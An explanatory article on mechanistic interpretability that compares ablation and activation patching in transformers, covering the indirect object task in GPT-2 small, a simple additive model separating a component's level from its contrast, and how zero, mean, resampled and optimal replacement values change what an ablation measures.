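# Do ablation and activation transplantation measure the same causal role in a model?

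## What the two interventions do

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Much of the field's evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes one part of the network while it runs and measures how the answer changes. The two most common are ablation and transplantation. An *ablation* replaces what a part has computed with a value meant to carry no information about the current input, such as zero or an average. A *transplantation*, which most papers call activation patching, replaces it with what the same part computed on another input. Both test whether the part has a causal role in some behaviour, but they often give conflicting results for the same part of the same model.

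### How a transformer adds up its answer

Most of these experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at a single position. The heads and the MLP each read the vector, compute an output and add it to the vector instead of overwriting it. The running total at a position is called the *residual stream*.

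GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 on which researchers have tried out many of these methods, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Leaving aside some constant terms, its residual stream at the end of a run is the sum

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{11}\sum_{h=0}^{11} a_{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{11} m_\ell$$

where $x_0$ encodes the token and its position, $a_{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ of layer $\ell$ wrote, and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP of layer $\ell$ wrote. A final step, the unembedding, turns this vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and the model's prediction favours the tokens with the highest ones. A head can therefore affect the answer in two ways: directly, because its output is a term in the sum, and indirectly, because later heads and MLPs read that term and compute something different as a result.

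A *component* is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP layer or a direction in the space of internal states. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's *activation* as the result it computes on a particular input. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* introduces TransformerLens, a software library in which every activation has a "hook point". When the run reaches a hook point, the library passes the current value to a function the researcher has written and continues with whatever the function returns. The edit affects only the computation downstream of it, not the weights or anything upstream. In the notebook's first example, zeroing one first-layer head in this way raises the model's loss on a sentence (its average error in predicting each next token) from 3.999 to 5.453.

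### The indirect object task

Both interventions have been tested on a small task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is the indirect object, Mary, rather than the subject, John, who appears twice. A model can solve the task with a simple rule, which is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out which heads of GPT-2 small carry out something like this rule. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, still regard that account as the closest approximation to ground truth for a realistic language model.

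The usual score is the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.5 means that the right name is about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Plain accuracy is lower, presumably because the right name must then beat every other token as well. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a 2026 audit, puts it at 79.7%. The forum version of a widely used guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommends the logit difference because it is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, and because it is close to linear in the residual stream, so contributions roughly add.

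Most experiments also need a second prompt. The *clean* prompt is the one on which the behaviour occurs. The *corrupted* prompt resembles it but lacks the feature that produces the right answer. One common corruption changes who does the giving ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"), which makes John the right answer. On eight prompts of this kind in TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, the logit difference is 3.55 on the clean versions and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. Wang and colleagues instead put in three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and the sentence has no single right answer. They labelled these sentences pABC. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of corruption matters, because a transplantation can only pick up components whose activations differ between the two prompts.

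Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven groups. When they ablated every head outside this set, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. The table lists the main heads in each group. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so 9.9, or L9H9, is head 9 in layer 9.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
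| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by attending to the token after the first "John", with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
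| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over the copying when the regular name movers are gone |

Three weaker heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) bring the total to 26.

### Both interventions on one head

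To ablate the name mover head L9H9, for example, a researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces the head's output at layer 9 with another value. The rest of the run continues from the edited stream, and the researcher compares the resulting logit difference with the original. The TransformerLens demo replaces the output with zero at the final token only, and the logit difference falls from 3.55 to 2.92. This drop is surprisingly small, because the head directly contributes 2.99 to the logit difference, and subtracting that alone would leave 0.57. Most of the discrepancy is due to later heads, whose outputs change when L9H9 is ablated.

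*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a transplantation as using two prompts and three runs. The first run, on the *donor* prompt, supplies the activation. The second, on the *receiver* prompt, shows what the model does without intervention. In the third, the researcher repeats the receiver run but overwrites the chosen activation with the donor's, then checks how far the output has moved towards the donor's answer. Papers often call the donor the source, and the receiver the destination, target or base.

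Either prompt can be the donor, and each direction has its own name:

- *Denoising* puts an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. The researcher looks for components that restore the right answer.
- *Noising* puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. The researcher looks for components whose replacement breaks the right answer.

For denoising, the TransformerLens demo rescales the result so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery of the clean one:

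$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Each term is a logit difference. Applying the procedure to the whole residual stream, one layer and one position at a time, shows where the relevant information is. In early layers, the only position that matters is the second subject token, where the two prompts differ. Around layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads, the effect moves to the final token. Applying the procedure to one head at a time identifies several of these heads.

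Noising can make a model prefer a different answer. Wang and colleagues ran the model on sentences in which the subject and the indirect object had traded places, then inserted the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads into the original runs. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Zero ablation inserts no information about a second answer.

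Denoising and noising can also disagree with each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured L9H9 both ways on 1,000 prompt pairs, whose clean and corrupted prompts differed in the pABC manner, and found an effect on the logit difference of +2.575 for denoising and +0.294 for noising. Both measurements use the same head and the same two activations, and differ only in the rest of the run.

### One operation under many names

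The names come from separate lines of work. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces one line to a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues, which applied causal mediation analysis to gender bias in transformers. This method divides an effect among the routes it takes. Causal tracing, activation patching and path patching followed the same logic. Another line came from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. Its experiments are interchange interventions, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) defines as swapping in a representation created for one input while the model processes another. A third method, causal scrubbing, tested a hypothesis about a network by resampling activations that should make no difference if the hypothesis was correct.

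The resulting vocabulary overlaps badly. The table sorts the common terms by what the researcher writes in and by which run receives it.

| Name | Value written in | Run that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation; "knock-out" in Kramár and colleagues | Zero | Clean |
| Mean ablation; "knockout" in most of Wang and colleagues' experiments | The component's average over a reference set | Clean |
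| Resample ablation; noising | The component's activation on a corrupted input | Clean |
| Denoising; "knock-in" | The component's activation on the clean input | Corrupted |
| Causal tracing, in its original sense | The component's activation on the clean input | The clean prompt with random noise added to its token embeddings |
| Interchange intervention; activation patching | The component's activation on another input | Either |

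Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term "causal tracing" because some researchers use it for denoising in general. *Path patching* is a narrower form of transplantation in which the researcher lets the donor's activation affect only chosen downstream components and holds other routes at their original values. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) distinguishes an activation graft, which copies a head's output from a mature model into an earlier training checkpoint, from a parameter transplant, which copies the head's learned weights and lets it compute a fresh output. Here, transplantation means moving activations only.

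Resample ablation can be classed as either method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists it as an ablation, alongside zero and mean ablation, and defines it as replacing an activation with its value on a corrupted input. This operation is also called noising, which Heimersheim and Nanda treat as one of the two main forms of patching. Kramár and colleagues go further and describe zero ablation as a special case of drawing a replacement from a baseline distribution, in which every draw is zero.

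The two interventions still differ in the values they insert and in their purpose. A transplanted activation is a value that the component produces on some input, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) builds this requirement into its worked example of interchange interventions. A mean usually is not such a value, which is why Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not treat Wang and colleagues' mean ablation as a patch from a corrupted prompt. Researchers who draw a donor at random want to remove information about the current input, and noising is then effectively an ablation. When they instead choose a donor because it leads to a particular other answer, they want to insert specific information.

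Ablation and noising both intervene on the clean run and differ only in the value they insert. Denoising intervenes on the corrupted run, so it differs from ablation in both the run and the value. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares ablation with denoising on five circuits found by a patching search. One score measured how much of the clean behaviour was recovered by placing clean activations in the corrupted run. The other measured the effect of zeroing the same sites in the clean run. The two scores differed by at least 0.224 and by as much as 0.852.

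Gaps this large raise the question of what each test measures. When the tests give different results for a component, the difference may reflect two distinct mechanisms, or it may come from the replacement value, from redundancy or compensation elsewhere in the model, or from internal states that the model never produces on ordinary inputs.

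## What each intervention measures in a simple additive model

Ablation and transplantation can give conflicting results for a component even when nothing else in the network changes in response to the intervention. Khemais (2026) shows this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, using an idealized model that keeps the transformer's addition of outputs in the residual stream and drops most of its other features. In this model, the two interventions measure different quantities, and both can be derived with simple arithmetic.

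### The replacement rule

In Khemais's model, component $i$ writes a fixed direction $v_i$ into the residual stream, scaled by a coefficient $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the input $x$. If $F_0(x)$ stands for everything else in the stream, the total is

$$F(x) = F_0(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, v_i$$

The network chooses between two answers, A and B, by a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the stream's entries plus a constant. Each direction $v_i$ therefore enters the resulting score with a fixed weight $\beta_i$:

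$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\, \alpha_i(x)$$

Here $s_0(x)$ is the part of the score that comes from $F_0(x)$ and the constant. A positive score means answer A and a negative score means answer B, in the same way that a positive logit difference in the indirect object task means "Mary" and a negative one means "John".

Suppose a researcher replaces $\alpha_i(x)$ with some other number $c$. Only one term of the sum changes, from $\beta_i \alpha_i(x)$ to $\beta_i c$, so the score moves by

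$$\beta_i\,\bigl(c - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

The rule holds for any replacement value. With $x_B$ for the receiver prompt and $x_A$ for the donor prompt, the common choices work out as follows:

- Zero ablation sets $c = 0$ and moves the score by $-\beta_i \alpha_i(x_B)$. It removes the component's *level*, the amount it contributes on the receiver prompt.
- A transplant sets $c = \alpha_i(x_A)$ and moves the score by $\beta_i(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B))$. This is the component's *contrast*, the difference between its contributions on the two prompts.
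- Mean ablation sets $c$ to an average coefficient and measures how far the receiver's contribution lies from the average one.

The choice of $c$ matters a great deal. A component can have a large level on both prompts and no contrast, or a small level on the receiver and a large contrast because of its contribution on the donor. Khemais concludes that neither quantity bounds the other.

In the additive model, reversing the direction of a transplant does not change the size of its effect. Putting the donor's coefficient into the receiver run moves the score by the contrast, and putting the receiver's coefficient into the donor run moves it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The additive model therefore cannot produce the gap between denoising and noising that L9H9 shows in GPT-2 small. That gap requires interaction, meaning that a component's effect depends on the state of the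 rest of the model, whereas level and contrast can disagree without it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that interaction vanishes when the downstream computation is affine (linear plus a constant).

### Two cases worked through

Khemais constructs a case in which a transplant flips the decision but an ablation does not. The component has weight $\beta = 1$, and its coefficient is −0.5 on the receiver prompt and 1 on the donor prompt. The receiver's score is −1, so the network answers B.

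A transplant replaces the coefficient −0.5 with 1, which raises the score by 1.5 to +0.5 and changes the answer to A. Zero ablation raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5. Replacing the coefficient with its mean over the two prompts, 0.25, raises the score by 0.75, to −0.25. The answer stays B under both ablations, so if we only count changed answers, the component appears to matter under transplantation but not under ablation.

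Zero ablation can also flip an answer that a transplant leaves unchanged. Suppose the receiver's score is again −1 and the weight is 1, but the coefficient is −2 on both prompts. Zero ablation removes the −2, which raises the score to +1 and flips the answer. Transplanting the coefficient or replacing it with the mean of the pair changes nothing, because both replacement values are also −2.

| Intervention on the receiver | Score when the coefficients are −0.5 (receiver) and 1 (donor) | Score when the coefficient is −2 on both prompts |
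|---|---|---|
| None | −1 (answer B) | −1 (answer B) |
| Transplant from the donor | +0.5 (answer A) | −1 (answer B) |
| Zero ablation | −0.5 (answer B) | +1 (answer A) |
| Mean of the two prompts | −0.25 (answer B) | −1 (answer B) |

A component whose coefficient is −2 on both prompts acts as a fixed bias towards B. In the indirect object task, for instance, a head might always favour "John" a little because it is a common name. Without the bias, the network would answer A on this prompt, but the bias carries no information about which of the two prompts the network has received. Mean ablation over a wider set of prompts might still detect it. If the coefficient averaged −0.5 over that set, mean ablation would raise the score by 1.5 and flip the answer.

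The table also shows that replacing a coefficient with its mean over the two prompts always moves the score exactly half as far as the transplant does. This replacement is called an ablation, but it measures the contrast between the prompts. Whether an ablation measures a level or a contrast depends on the replacement value.

### Ablation as an uncontrolled dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, turn this observation into a scale. Let $m$ be the mean of a component's coefficients on the two prompts, and let $\Delta$ be the donor's coefficient minus the receiver's. They assign any replacement value $c$ a dose

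$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - c)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the receiver's value unchanged, a dose of 0 replaces it with the pair mean, and a dose of −1 is a full transplant. Zero ablation corresponds to a dose of $2m/\Delta$, which depends entirely on the two prompts.

In Khemais's case $m$ is 0.25 and $\Delta$ is 1.5, so zero ablation has a dose of one third. It moves the score a third as far as the transplant does, in the same direction. If the coefficients were instead −2 on the receiver and −1.9 on the donor, the dose would be −39 and zero ablation would move the score 20 times as far as the transplant. When the two coefficients are equal, the dose is undefined, because no multiple of a zero contrast can bring a nonzero coefficient to zero.

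Ahmad and colleagues applied the scale to four instruction-tuned language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as they judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. For each pair of a true and a false statement, the researchers calculated the doses that zero ablation and dataset-mean ablation gave these neurons. The doses varied from pair to pair, and some fell far outside the range between the two natural values. Dataset-mean ablation was close to neutral on average but not on individual pairs, because dividing a small offset by a small contrast can produce a large dose. Averaging the effect of zero ablation over many prompts therefore mixes interventions of very different strengths, some of which push the component much further than a transplant would.

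### Redundancy without repair

Khemais's construction works for any number of identical components, which makes it a model of redundancy. In an example with three components, each has weight 1 and a coefficient of −0.5 on the receiver and 1 on the donor, and the rest of the network contributes +0.5 on both prompts. The receiver's score is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the donor's is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. Transplanting any one of the three components raises the receiver's score to +0.5 and flips the answer. Zeroing one raises the score to −0.5, zeroing two gives a tie at 0, and only zeroing all three gives +0.5 and flips the answer.

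In this example each component can change the answer by itself, but none is needed by itself. The example differs from self-repair because the surviving components do not change their outputs to make up for the loss of another. Khemais points out that the two can look alike from outside. A researcher who ablates components one at a time and finds that the answer stays the same has not yet shown that any component compensated.

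The redundancy here also depends on what the researcher records. Each ablation raises the score by 0.5, so the logit difference changes every time, but the count of flipped answers doesn't change after the first ablation alone.

Khemais attributes this kind of disagreement to redundancy, but the same arithmetic works with a single component. If the rest of the network contributes −0.5 on both prompts, the receiver's score is −1 and the donor's is +0.5. A transplant still flips the answer, and zeroing the component still leaves −0.5. Answer B survives in this case because the network falls back on a default when the component contributes nothing. A successful transplant and a failed ablation of one component therefore can't show whether the network has a default or a set of spare components. Ablating the suspected spares together would help distinguish the two, because a default would survive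 that as well.

Trained language models also contain a stronger kind of redundancy, which the additive model leaves out. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the connections between components by how their effects combine at the receiving component. In an ADDER gate, the inputs add up, as in Khemais's model. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, so removing one of two inputs barely changes the receiving component's output, and even the logit difference barely changes. In an AND gate, all inputs are necessary.

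On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect, while removing two from an ADDER gate had far more effect than removing one. The OR result follows partly from how they classified connections. They labeled a connection OR if denoising found it and noising missed it, and noising misses connections whose removal has little effect. Their comparison with the circuit of Wang and colleagues is more informative. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, whereas the AND gates typically joined heads with different functions, as expected if OR gates consist of interchangeable copies.

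### The test on small trained networks

Khemais checked the theory on small transformers trained for the purpose. Each has four layers with four attention heads, and a vocabulary of eight symbols and two markers. The input lists three key–value pairs, then a marker and one more symbol, and the network must output a value. After marker A, the last symbol is the key to look up. After marker B, it is what the key maps to under a fixed scrambling of the symbols, so the network must undo the scrambling before looking up the value. A network that ignores the marker makes a recognizable mistake in one of the two formats, either looking up a scrambled symbol without unscrambling it or unscrambling a symbol that is already the key.

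Khemais chose components by transplanting the output of each head and each MLP from one format into the other and keeping those that moved the score far enough towards the donor's. In the main set of five networks, a component had to close at least a quarter of the gap between the two scores, averaged over eight prompt pairs. Each of these networks had at least two such components. Khemais ablated a component by removing from its output weights the few directions along which its activations had differed most between formats.

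The direct comparison of the two interventions comes from another network, where the search found a single sufficient component, the first-layer MLP. Over 20 new prompt pairs, transplanting its output flipped the answer in 85% of cases and gave a median recovery of 1.043, where 1 means that the receiver's score reaches the donor's. Ablating the same component left 57% of the receiver-format answers correct. Nearly all the other answers were those given by looking up the displayed symbol directly, so the ablation had removed the unscrambling and left the lookup intact.

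The two tests disagree here, though less sharply than in the worked case. The ablation spoils 43% of the answers, so it does not show that the component is dispensable. It also removed only selected directions, so some of the MLP's useful output may have survived. Because the search found only one sufficient component, the result is not evidence of redundancy, and a default answer would explain it equally well.

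The construction does not support Khemais's reading of the recovery above 1 as evidence of redundancy. With three identical components, one transplant moves the score by 1.5 out of a gap of 4.5, a recovery of one third, and with $n$ components the recovery is $1/n$. In the additive model, a recovery above 1 requires the rest of the network to have a contrast of the opposite sign, which normally offsets part of the transplanted component's contrast. An overshoot of 4% could also come from a small departure from additivity.

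The effect of levels is clearer in another of the networks. Deleting the relevant directions of one attention head made the network unscramble 93% of the format-A symbols, which it should have taken at face value, while it still answered 96.3% of format-B cases correctly. When Khemais also deleted the MLP's relevant directions in the same layer, the error reversed. The network took 97.7% of the format-B symbols at face value and answered 99.7% of format-A cases correctly.

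A larger ablation of the same mechanism produced the opposite mistake. In the additive model, removing the whole contrast between two prompts gives both the same score, and so the same answer. That answer depends on the levels the ablation removes along with the contrast. For the larger ablation, Khemais measured a shift of 6.3 logits common to both prompts, which is enough to reverse the sign of the average score of 4.2.

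### Editing weights and editing activations

For a single component, Khemais proves that an intervention has the same result whether it changes one run of the network, as a transplant does, or every run, as a weight edit does. Khemais nevertheless uses this difference to present transplantation and ablation as operations on different objects. Suppose a component computes an internal activation $a(x)$ and multiplies it by an output matrix $W$ before writing to the residual stream. Let $P$ be a projection onto the directions the researcher wants to delete. Deleting them from the weights gives the output $[W(I-P)]\,a(x)$, which is the same vector as $W\,[(I-P)\,a(x)]$, the output from deleting them from the activation. The edit comes after the component computes $a(x)$, so it cannot change $a(x)$, and every later component receives the same input either way.

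Khemais's measurements agree with the proof. On 400 new inputs for each of the five networks, the two routes differed by at most 0.0000077 logits, which is rounding error on scores of typically 4 to 8 logits. The routes are equal only if the activation edit covers every token position, because edited weights act at all of them. Zeroing a head's output only at the final token, as in the TransformerLens demo, is a narrower intervention than zeroing its weights.

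The MLP experiment would therefore still have given 57% if Khemais had edited activations instead of weights. Its result differs from the transplant's because the two interventions put different values in place of the original, regardless of whether they do so through the weights or the activation.

### Where the additive model fails

The replacement rule assumes that the readout is linear and that changing one component doesn't change the others. Khemais's main networks satisfy the first assumption by design, because they have no normalization before the unembedding. Most language models do normalize there, dividing the residual stream by a measure of its size, so removing one component's output rescales the contributions of all the others.

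Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much the normalization divisor matters when estimating each attention head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token in GPT-2 small. They compared a linear estimate, which holds the divisor at its original value, with the true effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the divisor. The linear estimate was off by 49% of the true effect on average. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing each normalization step in turn with division by a constant, and the error in the resulting model was zero.

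Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which quickly estimates the effect of a transplant as the difference between the two activations times the slope of the score at the receiver. This is the replacement rule with a measured slope in place of $\beta$. On 480 indirect object prompts, the estimates were no more accurate in the model without normalization than in a comparable model with it. Baroni and colleagues attribute the remaining error to other nonlinear parts of the transformer.

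One of these is the MLP, which reads what the heads in its own layer have just written. Let $r$ be the residual stream after the heads of a layer have added their outputs, $\eta$ the part that an ablation removes from one head, and $g$ the layer's normalization and MLP taken together. The additive model predicts that the ablation changes the stream by $-\eta$. The actual change at the end of the layer is

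$$-\eta + \bigl[g(r - \eta) - g(r)\bigr]$$

Khemais calls the bracketed term the interaction and shows that, to a first approximation, it grows in proportion to $\eta$. Ablating only the MLP produces no such term, because nothing else in its layer takes its output as input. The term covers more than what Vaidyanathan and colleagues mean by interaction. If $g$ were affine, the term would still contain the head's indirect effect through the MLP, but that effect would not depend on the state of anything else. The replacement rule would still hold, with $\beta$ including both the direct and indirect effects.

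Khemais ablated 39 sets of components in the five trained networks to find out how badly the additive model fails in practice. For each set, Khemais measured the largest gap in logits between the additive prediction and the network's score after the weight edit, and the share of inputs on which the additive model predicted the edited network's answer. Predictions tended to be worse for sets with larger gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The correlation was −0.90 over 15 sets on a second task with a smaller network, where Khemais lowered the threshold for including components to get enough sets to compare.

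These correlations are less impressive than they look. Both measures compare the same predictions with the same network, one in logits and the other in answers, so a strong correlation is expected. Many of the sets also overlap because they are drawn from the same few components.

Khemais had originally hoped to find a usable cutoff. In the first 14 sets, the additive model worked whenever the gap was below 6.78 logits and failed whenever it was above 9.95, and no set fell in between. When Khemais applied this rule unchanged to all 39 sets, nine violated it and seven fell between the two values. Khemais withdrew the cutoff and kept only the claim that larger gaps go with worse predictions.

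All this evidence comes from tiny networks that Khemais trained on artificial tasks. The companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, studies the same five networks and a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In the small networks, sets that spanned several layers departed from the additive prediction by a median of 0.30 logits. The departure was small because larger effects often cancelled, including effects between layers, which had a median of 0.59 logits.

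For the pretrained model, Khemais used five pairs of indirect object sentences and searched 364 heads and MLPs for a group of up to six whose joint transplant recovered the donor's answer. The published figures allow a check on the additive model that is unaffected by the difference between level and contrast. If transplanting a group recovers a fraction $R$ of the gap between two prompts, then in the additive model the group carries that fraction of the contrast, so zeroing it on both prompts must leave $1 - R$ of the gap. Removing the group's level may shift both scores, but the gap between them changes only by the contrast the group carries.

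| Names in the sentence pair | Share of the gap recovered by the transplant | Share left after zeroing, as the additive model predicts | Share left after zeroing, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary/John | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.245 |
| Alice/Bob | 0.963 | 0.037 | 0.224 |
| Sarah/Tom | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Anna/Mike | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.761 |
| Lucy/Sam | 0.673 | 0.327 | 0.396 |

The prediction is close only for Lucy and Sam. For Anna and Mike, transplanting the activations of six components was enough to transfer the whole answer from one run to the other, but setting all six to zero still left three quarters of the original distance between the two prompts. Khemais calls the results on this model "genuinely mixed". Five sentence pairs are too few to show how common such failures are, but in these cases the difference between level and contrast cannot account for the disagreement. Some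 of it must come from how the rest of the model responds to the zeros or to the transplanted activations.

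## Zero, mean, resampled and optimal replacement values

An ablation's effect on the rest of the model depends on what the researcher inserts in place of the original activation. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no value that marks a component's output as missing, so every ablation must insert some value. Most researchers use zero, a mean or an activation resampled from another input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a fourth choice, the constant that damages the model's performance least. Ablations that use different values test different things, and the results of two ablations of the same component can differ as much as those of an ablation and a transplant.

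### What each value keeps, removes and adds

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on an input $x$ into two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a reference set of inputs, and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from that average on input $x$. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, so the two ablations give nearly the same result when the average is close to zero.

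The information in a mean activation depends on the reference set used to compute it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the set and preserve what is constant. Every sentence in the indirect object task calls for a name, so a head's average over these sentences can still carry the signal that a name comes next. Mean ablation over this set therefore tests what the head contributes to choosing between the names, while zero ablation also removes any contribution it makes to predicting a name at all.

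A resampled activation equals $\mu + \delta(x')$, where $x'$ is another input drawn from the set. It keeps what the two inputs share and replaces the receiver's deviation with the donor's. The effect also depends on the pool of donors. Ahmad and colleagues show that if the pool is generic text, on which many neurons average close to zero, resampling amounts on average to zero ablation plus noise.

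When the donor is a matched corrupted prompt, as is usual in noising, Li and Janson call the replacement *counterfactual ablation*. They class it as a *partial* ablation because the replacement still depends on the current input through the words the two prompts share. Zero, a mean, a random draw and a fitted constant are all *total* ablations, meaning that the inserted value does not depend on the current input. According to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the choice of which name to change in the corrupted prompt can greatly affect which components a transplant picks out.

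| Replacement value | What it keeps | What it removes | What it adds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | The average and the deviation | A value the component may never produce | What happens if the component contributes nothing? |
| Mean | The average over the reference set | The deviation on this input | Sometimes a value the component never produces | What does the input-specific part contribute? |
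| Resampled | What donor and receiver share | The receiver's deviation | The donor's deviation | What happens if the information is wrong? |
| Optimal constant | Any constant contribution the model needs | Everything that varies with the input | As little misleading information as a constant allows | How well can the model do without this component's information? |

### Deleting information and inserting wrong information

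Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm the model's answer. *Deletion* removes information that the component carried about the current input, and *spoofing* inserts wrong information. A spoofed value may cause later components to process the input as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with other components' information about the input and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

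The difference shows up in a classifier that receives only two inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. On input $x$ it gives the first label a probability of 1, and on $x'$ it gives the second label a probability of 1. If the component's information is removed, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5. The loss, measured as the divergence from the original prediction, is then log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's activation from $x'$ while the model processes $x$, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite, even though both interventions remove the same information about $x$.

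Miller and colleagues found this contrast in a real model. Earlier researchers had located the part of Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays, and had tested it by replacing activations elsewhere with their means. When Miller and colleagues resampled those activations instead, accuracy fell to zero. They point out that a model with no information about the athlete should still be right a third of the time, which is the accuracy that mean ablation gives. A resampled activation pushes the model towards one wrong sport, so accuracy falls below chance. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where counterfactual values reduced accuracy more than zero or mean values did. The researchers expected this because counterfactual values mislead the model.

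These results suggest that resampling is a poor way to remove information, but it became popular as a way to test the hypothesis that a component doesn't matter for some behaviour. If the hypothesis is true, putting wrong information in the component won't change that behaviour. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to the mean.

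The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* raises three objections to ablating with zeros or means. First, neither value need resemble anything the component produces. Second, either can shift performance in arbitrary ways. For example, if setting a module to its mean happens to make the model output larger numbers, mean ablation will seem harmful on inputs where the output was already too high and helpful where it was too low. Third, a constant removes variation that the model may depend on.

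The appendix illustrates the last point with a hypothetical model trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. The model normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but it has learned to use M3 whenever M2 is off. Zeroing M2 barely changes the model's performance, so M2 seems irrelevant. Resampling M2 lowers performance considerably, because the model still uses M2's output, which is now wrong. Both results are correct, because the model can manage without M2 but does use it when it is working. The zero ablation is therefore not evidence that the model ignores M2.

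### Why equal averages can have unequal effects

Mean ablation and resample ablation have the same average effect if the rest of the model is linear, as in the additive formula, because the resampled values average out to the mean over many draws. Even one nonlinear step can make their average effects differ.

Suppose a component's activation $a$ is 4 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half, so its mean is 2. A later neuron adds $f(a) = \min(a, 2)$ to the score, which stops increasing once $a$ reaches 2.

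| Replacement | Neuron's output when the activation was 4 | Neuron's output when the activation was 0 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Resampled (0 or 4) | 0 or 2, on average 1 | 0 or 2, on average 1 | 2 |
| Optimal constant (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On a prompt where the activation was 4, mean ablation doesn't change the neuron's output, while resampling lowers it by 1 on average. This is because mean ablation averages the activations before applying $f$, while resampling averages the outputs of $f$. The mean also represents missing information poorly in this example, because the neuron's output is the same for 2 as for 4. The constant that minimizes squared error is 1, which gives an output halfway between the two normal ones.

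Even in a linear model, mean ablation and resampling can differ under some scores. If the neuron computed $f(a) = a/2$, both ablations would give an average output of 1, but the squared error would be 1 for the mean and 2 for resampling, because each draw gives either 0 or 2. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the rest of the model is linear and the loss is squared error. Neither condition holds for most measurements on language models.

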